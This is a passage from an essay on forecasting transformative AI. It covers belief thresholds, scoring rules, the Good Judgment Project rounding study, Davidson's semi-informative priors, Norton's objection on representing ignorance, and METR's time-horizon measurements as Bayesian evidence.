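Learning that one belief is true can also require a forecaster to give up another. Rooyakkers (2025), in *Dutch Strategies, Accuracy-Dominance, Lockean Beliefs, and their Plannings*, extends the accuracy argument to plans for changing one's beliefs. The plan with the highest expected accuracy is to believe, after each possible piece of evidence, whatever would then have a high enough credence. Suppose 2030 begins without transformative AI, as the forecaster believed it would, and the forecaster has learned nothing else relevant. The credence in "before 2040" falls from 75% to 0.5 ÷ 0.75, or about 67%, which is below the threshold, so the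 forecaster must give up that belief.

These beliefs are odd, but a bookmaker could not exploit them. In a betting version that Rooyakkers describes, a person with a threshold of 0.7 will pay 70 cents for a ticket that returns $1 if something they believe is true. Suppose the forecaster also believed that transformative AI will *not* come in the 2030s. Tickets on all three beliefs would cost $2.10, and exactly two would pay out whatever happened, for a certain loss of 10 cents. No probability distribution gives all three propositions a credence of 70%. The forecaster's actual beliefs do fit a distribution, the one they came from, so they lead to no certain loss.

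Many other distributions fit them as well:

| | Before 2030 | In the 2030s | Later or never |
|---|---|---|---|
| First forecaster | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Second forecaster | 2% | 69% | 29% |
| Third forecaster | 29% | 69% | 2% |

All three forecasters should believe "before 2040" and "not before 2030", and suspend judgement on the 2030s. A government deciding what to have ready by 2030 would want to know whether the risk is 2% or 29%, but it could not find that out from their beliefs.

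### A rule that keeps beliefs together

The philosopher Hannes Leitgeb proposed a stricter rule, which *Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability* (2025) develops. A person's strongest belief, the conjunction of everything they believe, must be *stable*, meaning that their credence in it would stay above the threshold after they learned anything that did not contradict it. Beliefs under this rule are always consistent with one another, because they all follow from the strongest one.

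The forecaster who gives the three periods 25%, 50% and 25% loses a lot of accuracy by turning these credences into beliefs. "Before 2040" is not stable, because its credence would fall from 75% to 50% if the forecaster learned that transformative AI will not come in the 2030s. "Not before 2030" fails for the same reason, and "in the 2030s" has too low a credence to start with. The forecaster is left believing only that the date falls in one of the three periods.

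Less even distributions do better. If the percentages were 30, 60 and 10, the credence in "before 2040" would be 90%, and it would still be 75% if the forecaster learned that transformative AI would not arrive in the 2030s. The belief would be stable. But suppose the forecaster divides the same distribution into single years, with 10% for each of the three years before 2030 and 6% for each year of the 2030s. If they then learned that transformative AI will come either in 2035 or not before 2040, the credence in "before 2040" would be 6 ÷ 16, or 37.5%. The belief is no longer stable, although the forecaster has only divided the future more finely. This is a serious defect for questions about dates, which have no natural unit.

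### Beliefs as best guesses

Dorst does not think one threshold suits every question. In one of his examples, Steve holds 480 of the 1,000 tickets in a lottery, and 520 other people hold one each. The natural answer to "Who do you think will win?" is "Steve", but the natural answer to "Do you think Steve will win or lose?" is that he will lose.

According to Dorst, the first question lowers the penalty for naming the wrong winner because it asks for a name. If a right answer earns 1 point, reducing the penalty from 2 points to 0.923 lowers the threshold for naming someone from 67% to 48%, which is just low enough to name Steve. The second question treats winning and losing alike, so the more likely answer is best. If Steve held only five tickets and everyone else held one, he would still be the most likely winner, but most people would say they had no idea. They might name him if asked for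 "just your best guess".

Similarly, the forecaster who puts 50% on the 2030s could answer "When do you think it will come?" with "in the 2030s". A listener who repeated this as a firm prediction would leave out the question it answered.

One objection is that a movable threshold could justify any set of beliefs. Dorst replies that the thresholds come from what people in a conversation want to know, and that they constrain each other. If the threshold for a proposition falls below one-half, the threshold for its negation must rise far enough above one-half that nobody should believe both.

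Dorst also uses the result to argue that beliefs are nothing over and above credences. He imagines a philosopher who claims to have discovered a new mental attitude, "thredence", which people have towards anything they give a credence of at least 0.3 but less than 0.4. Nobody needs thredences, since anyone who knows a person's credences already knows their thredences. Dorst thinks the same is true of beliefs, if we also know which questions matter to the person.

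Defenders of belief want an attitude that rules out the alternatives and supplies premises for reasoning. Dorst agrees that people need such an attitude, but says it is certainty, the highest credence. If he is right, a forecaster with a credence of 75% can have a best guess but should not plan as if the alternatives did not exist. The accuracy argument would then support a much weaker kind of belief than its defenders hoped for.

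### Stating a belief as a certainty

A belief is accurate if it is true, but *Guesswork* (Horowitz 2026) calls it "somewhat mysterious" in what sense a credence can be right or wrong. Scoring rules give one answer, and they also measure how much accuracy a forecaster loses by replacing a credence with a flat statement.

Suppose a forecaster has a credence of p and states a probability of q. The expected Brier score is

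p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (p − q)²

The term p(1 − p) comes from the forecaster's uncertainty, and no choice of q can reduce it. The term (p − q)² is the cost of stating something other than p. For a credence of 75%, the expected scores are:

| Stated probability | Expected Brier score | Expected log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 75% | 0.1875 | 0.56 |
| 90% | 0.21 | 0.65 |
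| 99% | 0.245 | 1.16 |
| 100% | 0.25 | infinite |

A forecaster who has 75% credence that the Singularity will come before 2040, but states it as a certainty, raises the expected Brier score from 0.1875 to 0.25, which is a third worse. Stating 50%, as if the question were a coin toss, would give the same expected score.

Log loss gives a larger penalty. If transformative AI has not come before 2040, someone who stated 100% gave the actual outcome a probability of zero, so their loss is infinite. A 25% chance of that outcome makes the expected loss infinite, as would a chance of one in a million. Similarly, a gambler who divides all their money among the horses but puts nothing on the winner has nothing left to bet on the next race.

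People state certainties surprisingly often. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, studied a large set of political forecasts in which 19% of the probabilities were exactly 0% or 100%. They had to change these to 1% and 99% to calculate log scores.

A forecaster whose probabilities score well can still make poor yes-or-no judgements. Suppose two forecasters give 69% and 71% to something that turns out to be true. Their Brier scores are almost the same, at 0.096 and 0.084, but with a threshold of 70% only the second has a true belief. Douven and Marjieh (2026) tested, on a large set of probability judgements, which scoring rule best predicts whether people make correct judgements at a given threshold. No rule was best at every threshold. The spherical score, which divides the probability given to the outcome by a measure of how concentrated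 the whole forecast is, did best at low thresholds. A relative of the Brier score called Power 3 did best at high ones. The Brier score and log loss rarely came first. Anyone deciding whose yes-or-no answers to trust should therefore score those answers directly, using their own values of R and W.

*How inaccurate is your total doxastic state?* (2014) describes another problem with scoring beliefs and credences together. Suppose someone gives rain 71% and no rain 35%, which add up to 106%. Changing these to 68% and 32% improves the total Brier score whether or not it rains, which is the usual argument for obeying the laws of probability. But if belief requires a credence of at least 70%, the change also removes the belief in rain. If it does rain, the person loses the points for a true belief, which can easily outweigh the small improvement in the credences. Dorst avoids the problem by correcting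 the credences first and then working out the beliefs. Forecasters would do well to use the same order, since someone who starts from a verdict may be tempted to adjust the numbers to suit it.

### Rounding 888,328 forecasts

In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately gave the Bay of Pigs invasion about a 30% chance of success. They told President Kennedy only that the plan had "a fair chance of success", and he took this to mean the odds were favourable. Friedman and colleagues use this story to introduce the question of whether vague language also discards real information. Many analysts had argued that it does not, because world politics is too complex for the difference between 60% and 70% to mean anything.

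The data came from the Good Judgment Project, which took part in forecasting tournaments that a US intelligence research agency ran between 2011 and 2015. Altogether, 1,832 people made 888,328 forecasts on 380 yes-or-no questions, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb before a certain date. The researchers divided the scale from 0% to 100% into categories that match the ways in which intelligence analysts express uncertainty, and replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its category:

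- Two categories stand for phrases such as "we believe" or "we judge", which reveal only that the analyst thinks something is more likely than not. A forecast of 60% or 95% becomes 75%.
- Three categories stand for low, moderate and high confidence. A forecast of 95% becomes 83%.
- Seven categories stand for expressions such as "unlikely" and "very likely". The researchers tried seven equal categories and also the unequal ones in the official US guidelines of 2015.

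They then compared the Brier scores before and after rounding. The table gives the average increase in error per question, with the median in brackets:

| Group | Average score before rounding | Two categories | Three categories | Seven equal categories | Seven official categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All forecasters | 0.153 | 31% (22%) | 12% (7%) | 1.9% (1.2%) | 0.7% (0.9%) |
| Untrained people working alone | 0.189 | 15% (10%) | 6% (4%) | 0.5% (0.2%) | 0.5% (0.6%) |
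| Trained people working in teams | 0.136 | 49% (30%) | 18% (11%) | 3.3% (2.4%) | 0.8% (0.9%) |
| Superforecasters | 0.093 | 562% (142%) | 236% (55%) | 40% (10%) | 6.1% (1.7%) |

Better forecasters lost more accuracy. The largest percentage increases in error look worse than they are, because superforecasters often had almost no error to begin with. Someone who gives 98% to an event that happens scores 0.0004, and rounding to 75% raises this more than 150-fold, to 0.0625. For a well-calibrated forecaster, rounding to 25% or 75% adds at most 0.0625 to the expected score, because it moves a forecast by at most 25 percentage points.

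Treating "we believe" as 75% is also generous, because many listeners take a stated belief as plain fact, which amounts to 100%. For any credence between 50% and 87.5%, 100% is further off than 75%. The forecaster with 75% on "before 2040" would lose nothing from the researchers' rounding, but would lose 0.0625 if listeners took the belief as certain.

Most of the loss in accuracy disappeared with seven categories. For the average superforecaster, distinctions finer than about 11 categories made no measurable difference. Ordinary forecasters sometimes benefited from rounding at the extremes. When Friedman and colleagues rounded these forecasters' estimates between 0% and 14% to the middle of that range, the median error fell slightly under the Brier score and by 7.5% under a logarithmic score. Very low probabilities from people without a strong record therefore deserve some suspicion.

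Precision did not depend much on education, skill with numbers or style of thinking. Forecasters made more informative distinctions if the project had randomly assigned them to about an hour of probability training or to a team. One weakness is that the project did not randomly assign forecasters to use words or numbers. The researchers instead calculated how much accuracy would have been lost by using words, which assumes that forecasters would have had the same opinions either way.

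The average forecast horizon was 76 days, with a standard deviation of 80 days. To check whether easy questions explained the result, the researchers separated out forecasts made within two weeks of a question's closing date that gave a probability of 5% or less, or 95% or more. They divided the rest into three groups by horizon and found broadly the same results in each. But the tournament had no questions about events several years away, and the researchers warn that they cannot draw conclusions about such forecasts from their data.

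The study mainly weakens one argument for refusing to put numbers on the Singularity, because it shows that people's percentages can carry more information than words even when a subject is complicated and has no formula or long run of similar cases. The study doesn't show that anyone can tell a 20% chance of the Singularity by 2050 from a 25% chance. People in the tournament could revise their forecasts as news came in, and they soon learned how their earlier ones had turned out. Someone forecasting 2050 won't get such a result for decades.

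The study suggests a check that AI forecasters could run on themselves. They could round their old forecasts on narrower questions, such as whether a model will pass a given test within a year, and see whether their scores get worse. If rounding to the nearest 10% makes no difference, they have little reason to think the final digit of a forecast for 2050 means anything. They would still have good reason not to round 25% down to "no".

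### When the credence is a range

The threshold rule requires a forecaster to have a single credence. Suppose a forecaster's credence in "before 2040" is imprecise, running from 60% to 85%. With R at 3 and W at 7, believing "before 2040" has an expected accuracy of −1 point at 60% and 1.5 points at 85%, so there is no single expected accuracy to maximise.

Kalpak, in *Imprecise decision theories for Lockeans*, compares three rules for such cases:

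- *E-admissibility* allows any option that is best according to at least one distribution in the set. Here it allows both belief and suspension.
- *Maximality* allows any option unless another one is better according to every distribution. It also allows both here.
- *Gamma-maximin* chooses the option whose worst expected result is least bad. It requires suspension here, because believing might be worth −1 and suspending is always worth 0.

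All three rules agree with the ordinary threshold when the credence is precise. But under each of them, what a person may believe about one question can depend on which other questions they are considering. Suppose a forecaster gives a 96% chance that either company A or company B will be first to build transformative AI, with a credence in each company that ranges from 16% to 80%. If the forecaster considers each company on its own, E-admissibility allows them to believe "A will be first" or "B will be first", because either belief scores 1 point on average if the credence in that company is 80%. If they consider both questions together, E-admissibility forbids believing both, since at least one belief must be false and the pair loses 4.4 points on average under every distribution in the range.

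Kalpak thinks this dependence is often reasonable, because the forecaster knows something about how the two questions are connected but very little about either alone. That seems right, but it makes a list of yes-or-no answers hard to interpret. A forecaster who answers twenty questions about AI one at a time could follow the rules on each and still end up with beliefs that no distribution in their range supports.

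### How large the outcome is

The statistician and former trader Nassim Taleb objects to yes-or-no forecasts in general, whether people express them as beliefs or as probabilities. *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs* (Taleb, 2019) gives the example of a trader who tells a manager that the market will go up. The manager is furious to discover that the trader has bet on a fall, but the forecast and the bet are consistent. If the market has a 70% chance of rising by 1% and a 30% chance of falling by 10%, the average change is 0.7% − 3%, or −2.3%, so betting on a rise would lose money on average even though the trader's belief is probably true.

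Neither R nor W helps with this, because they measure the value of being right, not the size of what happens. An investor who believes that each new company will fail may be right 49 times out of 50. But if the fiftieth returns a hundred times the investment, putting the same amount into all fifty would have doubled the investor's money.

Taleb thinks the problem is worst for quantities with *fat tails*, where rare, extreme cases account for much of the total. Human height has thin tails, while wealth and deaths in wars have fat ones. Under the thin-tailed normal distribution, if only one outcome in a thousand passes some level, the outcomes that pass it exceed it by less than a tenth on average. Under the distribution behind the saying that 20% of people own 80% of the wealth, the average outcome past any high level is about seven times that level. Losses of more than $1 billion would average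 about $7 billion, and losses of more than $10 billion would average over $70 billion. So there is no typical "collapse" or "disaster", and a forecaster who knows the probability of one still knows little about how much harm to expect. The Brier score gives a forecaster the same credit whether the disaster was small or enormous.

Taleb accepts yes-or-no forecasts when there are only two possible outcomes, such as whether a patient survives or which of two candidates wins an election. Whether an AI system passes a fixed test by a certain date also qualifies, but whether AI will transform the economy by 2040 does not. Two forecasters could both put the chance of transformation at 75%, even though one expects economic growth to double and the other sees a real chance that it will increase tenfold. Their forecasts would get the same score, but a government that believed the second forecaster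 would need very different plans.

A forecaster could remedy this by giving a distribution over sizes as well as dates, but Taleb himself says that estimates of size are much more sensitive than yes-or-no forecasts to errors in the forecaster's model. In the wealth example, the factor of seven depends on a single number, about 1.16, that describes how fat the tail is. If that number were 1.5, the factor would be three. Nobody has past cases from which to estimate that number for the economic effects of superhuman AI.

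## What a Bayesian can say when the evidence does not decide

A traveller who cannot remember switching off the gas can phone a neighbour and ask. If nobody answers, the traveller will find out on getting home, perhaps too late to prevent a fire. If the gas is off, no inspection will show whether the traveller turned the knob before or after putting on a coat, because the kitchen would be in the same state either way.

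Questions about the Singularity stay open for the same reasons, and the reason differs from one part of the hypothesis to another:

| Question | What the evidence can do |
|---|---|
| How fast is AI improving? | New measurements arrive every few months |
| Will machines match people at almost all cognitive work by 2035? | It has not settled the question so far, but will by the end of 2035 |
| Once machines improve themselves, will they go far beyond people or soon level off? | Both answers predict much the same observations until machines do most AI research, and later evidence may come too late to use |
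| What will the world be like after that? | It will come too late for anyone who has to prepare now |
| Will superhuman machines be conscious? | Rival answers may predict the same behaviour for ever |

The question about consciousness matters only if the Singularity requires computers to "wake up", in Vinge's phrase. Good defined ultraintelligence by what a machine can do, so a forecaster who uses his definition can ignore the question.

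A question can move from one row to another. A reader of the essay *Is your uncertainty resolvable?* suggests asking whether anyone currently sees an easy way to settle a question, rather than whether it could ever be settled, because it may be worth looking for a way to settle it.

### Two forecasters and the same evidence

Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the posterior equal to the prior, however much of it there is. A Bayesian can still state a probability, but it reflects only the prior. Two forecasters who began at 1% and 50% will still be at 1% and 50%.

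Evidence that favours a hypothesis by 10 to 1 has a very different effect. Suppose several independent pieces of such evidence reach both people:

| Pieces of evidence | First forecaster | Second forecaster | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 50% | 49 |
| 1 | 9% | 91% | 82 |
| 2 | 50% | 99% | 49 |
| 3 | 91% | 99.9% | 9 |
| 4 | 99% | 99.99% | 1 |

The first piece of evidence widens the gap between the two forecasters, although both treat it in the same way. When experts seem further apart after strong evidence about AI arrives, they may have started from different priors, so the wider gap does not show that one side is ignoring the evidence.

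In 1962 the mathematicians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a general theorem about how such opinions merge. It applies to two people who watch the same endless stream of observations and update by Bayes' rule. If neither assigns zero probability to anything the other considers possible, each can be certain that their predictions about the rest of the stream will become arbitrarily close.

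The condition about zero probabilities is stricter than it sounds because it also applies to what happens in the long run. Suppose one person is certain that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and another is certain that the chance is 60%. Both give every finite sequence of tosses a positive probability. But each gives zero probability to the long-run frequency that the other expects, so they will always disagree about the next toss, however many they have seen.

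The theorem also puts no limit on how long agreement takes. Someone whose prior is one in a billion needs nine pieces of 10-to-1 evidence to reach even odds, and a government may have to decide after the second. Most importantly for the Singularity, the theorem guarantees agreement only about the observations. If two hypotheses predict the same observations, two people can agree about everything they will ever see while one gives the first hypothesis a probability of 1% and the other gives it 50%.

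### Why nobody should expect their own credence to rise

Before new evidence arrives, a Bayesian already knows something about its effect. Today's credence must equal the average of the credences they might have tomorrow, weighted by how likely each one is. For a hypothesis H and a piece of evidence E that may or may not turn up,

p(H) = p(E) × p(H|E) + p(not E) × p(H|not E)

The first product is the probability that H is true and E turns up, and the second is the probability that H is true and E does not turn up. These two cases cover every way H can be true.

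Bostrom compares the result to the stock market. He writes that his opinions on big issues should move roughly in a random walk, because if he expected to be more confident in a year, he could raise his credence now. He adds that this holds only if his future self will be better informed and at least as rational. For example, someone who expects to be carried away by the excitement at a conference should not adopt the conference's opinions in advance.

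The rule allows a fall in credence to be more likely than a rise, provided the rise would be larger. Suppose a forecaster gives transformative AI a 75% chance of arriving before 2040, including a 10% chance of arriving within the next year. If the year passes without it and nothing else changes, the credence falls to 0.65 ÷ 0.9, or about 72%. The forecaster can be 90% sure of becoming slightly less confident, and the 10% chance of jumping to 100% balances this exactly. A forecaster whose credence falls a little every year may therefore have been reasonable throughout.

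*Is your uncertainty resolvable?*, which grew out of a conversation with the AI researcher Andrew Critch, describes two people who wonder whether an AI system is safe to switch on. One is 75% sure of eventually being 99% sure that it is. The other is 80% sure of eventually being 90% sure. As readers pointed out, each should also say what happens otherwise. Both could have a credence of 75% today:

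- The first has a 75% chance of ending at 99% and a 25% chance of ending at 3%.
- The second has an 80% chance of ending at 90% and a 20% chance of ending at 15%.

If a company will switch on the system only at a credence of 95% or more, the first person can plan for a probable launch, while the second already knows the launch will not happen unless better evidence turns up than they expect.

The averaging rule also limits how much a credence should move in total. By the time a question is settled, the squares of all the changes should add up, on average, to p(1 − p), where p is the starting credence. For someone who starts at 50%, this is 0.25, the same as 25 changes of ten percentage points. If a forecaster moves by ten points every week for a year, the squares add up to 0.52, and the forecaster has probably been overreacting to the news.

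Critics can also use the rule to accuse forecasters of reacting too late. After METR estimated in November 2026 that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, many people moved their forecasts earlier. Zvi Mowshowitz thought they were mostly correcting an earlier failure to update, and asked what they had expected a report from inside Anthropic to show. If the companies' own statements had made the result likely, forecasters should have updated when they read those statements.

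Lifland and colleagues calculated that METR's findings implied a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI itself. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been below 4% in even their boldest model-based forecast. Such an unexpected result justifies a big change, but it is also evidence against the model behind the forecast, and they went on to look for what was wrong with that model.

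### Where the prior comes from

The less the evidence decides, the more a forecast depends on the prior. One way to choose a prior is the *principle of indifference*, which gives equal credence to possibilities when nothing favours one over another. This works well for the six faces of a die, but badly when people can divide the possibilities in more than one natural way.

Suppose a forecaster knows only that human-level AI will need between 1 and 1,000,000 times as much computing power as some existing system. That knowledge does not determine the probability that 1,000 times as much will be enough. If every amount in the range is equally likely, the probability is about 0.1%. If the requirement is equally likely to fall in each tenfold range (1 to 10, 10 to 100, and so on), the probability is 50%, because three of the six ranges are below 1,000.

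A second approach is to favour simple hypotheses. In one version, each extra binary digit needed to state a hypothesis halves its prior. But simplicity does little to separate the hypotheses that matter most here. An exponential curve, which doubles at regular intervals, and a basic hyperbolic curve, which speeds up until it reaches infinity on a definite date, each take two numbers to write down. A curve that eventually flattens takes at least one more, for the level at which it stops, so the rule would give it a lower prior even though hardly anyone expects growth to continue for ever.

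Consistency doesn't select a prior either. In *Probability is Subjectively Objective*, Yudkowsky imagines someone born with a 90% credence that they will win the lottery. They judge every other credence to be a mistake, so they have no reason to change theirs, and anyone who judges them has to use another prior to do so. Yudkowsky still thinks the vast majority of priors are probably wrong, but that a person can only judge them from their own perspective. This causes no trouble with a lottery, since anyone can count the tickets, but for the Singularity the closest substitute is how often comparable efforts have succeeded.

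### Years of failure as trials

Tom Davidson developed this third approach in a 2021 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He asked what someone should have believed in 2021 if they had been isolated since 1956, when the field of AI began, and had learned each year only how much effort was going into AI and whether anyone had built AGI. By AGI he meant programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

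Davidson started from a rule that Pierre-Simon Laplace devised to estimate the probability that the sun will rise tomorrow. If it has risen on all N days so far, and one knows nothing else, that probability is (N + 1) ÷ (N + 2). This amounts to adding two imaginary days to the record, one with a sunrise and one without. For AGI, the record was 64 years of failure, so the chance of success was 1 in 66 in the next year and about 20% in the 16 years to the end of 2036.

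But Laplace's rule begins with a 50% chance of success in the very first year. Someone who followed it in 1956 would have given AGI a 91% chance of arriving within ten years. Davidson therefore let the first-year probability vary. If it is 1 in X, and one keeps Laplace's single imaginary success, then after n years of failure the chance of success within the next m years is

m ÷ (X + n + m − 1)

With X = 2 this gives Laplace's 20%. With X = 300, Davidson's central value, it gives 16 ÷ 379, or about 4%.

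To choose X, Davidson looked at reference classes such as ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build, and technologies that transform work and society. He favoured values between 100 and 1,000. He also tried counting effort in other ways, with a trial defined as a given percentage increase in total researcher-years or in the computing power used for the largest systems. Because he expected both to grow rapidly, the period to 2036 would contain many more trials, and the probabilities rise:

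| What counts as a trial | Low first-trial probability | Central | High | High, with serious work starting in 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| Growth in researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| Growth in computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

Finally, Davidson combined the methods, starting with 30% weight on each definition of a trial and 10% on AGI being impossible, then adjusting the weights for the failures so far. His central estimate was about an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Other choices he found plausible gave from 1% to 18% by 2036. He called the results *semi-informative priors* because they are based on some history but not on how close researchers seem to be to AGI.

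Under this method, decades of failure only slightly lower the chance of AGI arriving soon. With X = 300, a forecaster in 1956 would have given AGI a 5.1% chance of arriving in the next 16 years. After 64 years without AGI, the chance for the following 16 years would still have been 4.2%. Someone who gave a much lower figure in 2021 could not justify it by past failures, and must have thought from the outset that AGI would take many centuries.

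The weakness is that the answer depends mostly on X, which Davidson chose by judgement. The reference classes narrow the choice, but it still requires judgement because people can disagree about which technologies resemble AGI. Davidson described the weights as intuitive and invited readers to enter their own.

Davidson intended the 8% as a starting point to be updated with further evidence, and forecasters have since given much higher probabilities. Alexander's median for AGI is 2034, and Lifland and colleagues think that AI able to replace all of a leading company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development much. Mowshowitz is more cautious about 2027, but says he would be surprised if nothing close to a superhuman AI researcher existed by the end of 2028, also assuming no slowdown. These forecasts use different definitions from Davidson's,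 so they are not exact updates of his.

Even so, we can calculate that moving from the old figure of 8% to 50% requires evidence with a total likelihood ratio of about 11.5. If the evidence since 2021 had a likelihood ratio of 100, Davidson's low, central and high estimates of 1%, 8% and 18% would become 50%, 90% and 96%. The choice of prior would still matter, but anyone who now gives a probability of 1% would have to dispute the evidence or start from a prior far below Davidson's range.

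### Norton's objection about ignorance

The philosopher John Norton thinks the search for the right prior is mistaken from the start, because no probability distribution can represent complete ignorance. *The Bayesian Who Knew Too Much* (Benétreau-Dupin, 2014) explains his argument and defends a Bayesian reply.

Someone who is completely ignorant about a claim should be equally ignorant about its negation, which means giving each a probability of 50%. But suppose the person knows nothing about whether the Singularity will come in the 2030s, in the 2040s, or in neither decade. Giving each possibility 50% would make a total of 150%. Giving each a third avoids this, but then the person thinks the Singularity will probably *not* come in the 2030s, despite knowing nothing about when it will come.

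Norton also requires that a person who is ignorant about each of two mutually exclusive possibilities be just as ignorant about whether one or the other is true. Probabilities cannot satisfy this, because the probabilities of the two possibilities add up. The Singularity arriving in the 2030s or the 2040s has to be more probable than it arriving in the 2030s, unless the probability for the 2040s is zero.

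Benétreau-Dupin uses *The Tempest* to show why this matters. Most people have no idea whether the play has exactly 16,633 words. If they consider 20,000 lengths equally likely, they have to give this one a probability of 1 in 20,000. They would also give a tiny probability to the claim that Shakespeare wrote the screenplay of a 1956 film based on the play. They would be astonished to learn that the second claim was true, but not the first, and giving each claim a single probability doesn't capture that difference.

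The low number can also make weak theories look good. If a theory of Elizabethan drama gave the length of 16,633 words a probability of 1%, discovering that length would multiply the theory's odds relative to the even spread by 200. Norton thinks this support is unearned, because it comes from representing ignorance as a small probability on each of many possibilities.

Benétreau-Dupin replies that a Bayesian can represent ignorance by an imprecise credence, which is a set of probability distributions, rather than by a single probability. He compares the set to a committee whose members disagree but all update by Bayes' rule. The committee is neutral about a claim, with no shared opinion for or against it, if for every member who believes the claim to some degree, another disbelieves it to the same degree.

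The drawback of this reply is that a committee that includes every possible opinion can never learn. Evidence that favours a hypothesis by 10 to 1 moves a member from 0.1% to about 1%, but it also moves a member who started at 0.01% to 0.1%, and there is always another member who started lower. After any amount of such evidence, the committee's opinions still fill the whole range from 0% to 100%. To learn anything, the committee must exclude its most extreme members. If its opinions range from 1% to 50%, they will range from 9% to 91% after one piece of 10-to-1 evidence, and from 99% to 99.99% after four.

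Norton is therefore right about complete ignorance, but a completely ignorant person could not learn from evidence by Bayes' rule either. Hardly anyone is completely ignorant about the Singularity. A forecaster knows roughly how AI systems have improved and how much money companies are spending on them, which is enough to rule out some members of the committee. Norton's objection, like Deutsch's point about unknown outcomes, has more force against confident probabilities about what the world will be like after superhuman AI.

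A defender of precise credences can also explain why two claims with the same low probability can differ in how surprising they would be, by pointing to their very different consequences for other beliefs. Learning that Shakespeare wrote a film script in the twentieth century would overturn most of what a person knows about history, while learning the length of *The Tempest* would leave their other beliefs in place.

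### What the speed of progress can now tell

A forecaster's estimate of the speed of AI progress no longer depends mainly on the prior, because METR measures that speed with tests on which rival hypotheses predict different results. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR times skilled people on tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, then gives the same tasks to AI agents. An agent's *time horizon* is the length of task, in human working time, that it is expected to complete on half its attempts. The agent usually finishes much faster than a person would, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that it works for two hours.

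In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. Horizons had been doubling about every seven months since 2019, and there were signs that the pace had increased. METR (2026) later used an expanded set of tasks to estimate that horizons had doubled about every 131 days since 2023. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months and horizons of up to 27 hours on new and harder tasks.

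In March 2025, a forecaster might have compared the hypothesis that horizons double every seven months, which predicts about 7 hours by November 2026, with the hypothesis that they double every four months, which predicts about 32 hours. If the forecaster expected luck, errors and changes of test to throw off either prediction with a standard deviation of about one doubling, a result of 27 hours is about six times as likely on the faster hypothesis. A forecaster who gave the two hypotheses equal credence should now give the faster one about 86%, and one who gave it 20% should now give it about 60%.

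The measurements also test predictions. *METR Time Horizons*, written after METR's January update, put growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, a training method, took up a sizable share of computing power. A doubling time of 3.6 months is still tenfold growth a year, so the slowdown had not appeared by November. If growth has not slowed by the end of 2027, the prediction will have failed.

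How much the result matters for the Singularity depends on how well the tests represent AI research. METR's tasks are mostly self-contained and have answers that a computer can check, unlike much real work. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

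OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October, the share of research tasks that the company's agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. An agent that fails at more than half of such tasks is far from a 27-hour horizon. Naam, who relies on data of this kind, thinks the gap between METR's chart and AI's performance in practice is growing. He is right that the 27-hour figure does not describe everyday research. But OpenAI's success rates at least doubled in seven months, which is also evidence against the hypothesis that real-world progress has stalled.

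The same measurements are much weaker evidence about whether growth will become faster than exponential or level off. METR found that an exponential curve fitted its data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbolic curve. It did not try to fit a curve that flattens out, because the early part of such a curve looks exponential, and tiny differences in the data would produce very different estimates of the ceiling. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reports strong disagreement about whether growth will become faster than exponential as computing power and algorithms improve, which leads to vastly different forecasts. For now, a forecaster's opinion on this question comes largely from the prior.

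Evidence on whether AI is speeding up its own development should help most here, and some already exists. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic before METR published its estimate that the pace had doubled, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the researchers had found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and the researchers were very unsure how to combine it.

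Outsiders can therefore update only on the fact that METR reached this conclusion. Suppose an outsider thinks METR would report a doubled pace 80% of the time if the pace had doubled, and 40% of the time if progress were much slower. The likelihood ratio is 2, which raises a credence of 30% to 46%. The METR researchers saw the evidence itself, so they could reasonably have moved further in either direction. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said the missing material could have helped competitors speed up their own research. That is a serious reason for secrecy, but secrecy leaves governments and other forecasters with a weaker update than the full evidence might support.

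## Whether considering speculative hypotheses raises or lowers forecasting error

A forecaster who gave zero credence to time horizons doubling every four months could not have become more confident in that hypothesis after seeing METR's measurements, because Bayes' rule never raises a credence of zero. Giving a speculative hypothesis some probability allows evidence to raise it, but leaves less probability for the other hypotheses. People who imagine an event in detail also often come to think it more likely than it is.

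### The price of including a hypothesis

Suppose a forecaster predicts each quarter whether some measure of AI progress will jump. An ordinary hypothesis gives a jump a 20% chance every quarter, and a speculative one gives it 80%. The forecaster starts with a 5% credence in the speculative hypothesis, averages the two predictions by credence, and updates by Bayes' rule after each result. The first forecast is 0.95 × 20% + 0.05 × 80% = 23%. After ten quarters, the total log losses are:

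| Hypotheses the forecaster uses | Jumps in 8 quarters | Jumps in 2 quarters |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary only | 13.3 | 5.00 |
| Both, with 5% on the speculative one | 8.0 | 5.06 |
| Speculative only | 5.0 | 13.3 |

Including the speculative hypothesis lowers forecasting error by 5.3 points if jumps are common and raises it by about 0.05 points if they are rare. After eight jumps in ten quarters, the forecaster's credence in the hypothesis has risen from 5% to 99.5%.

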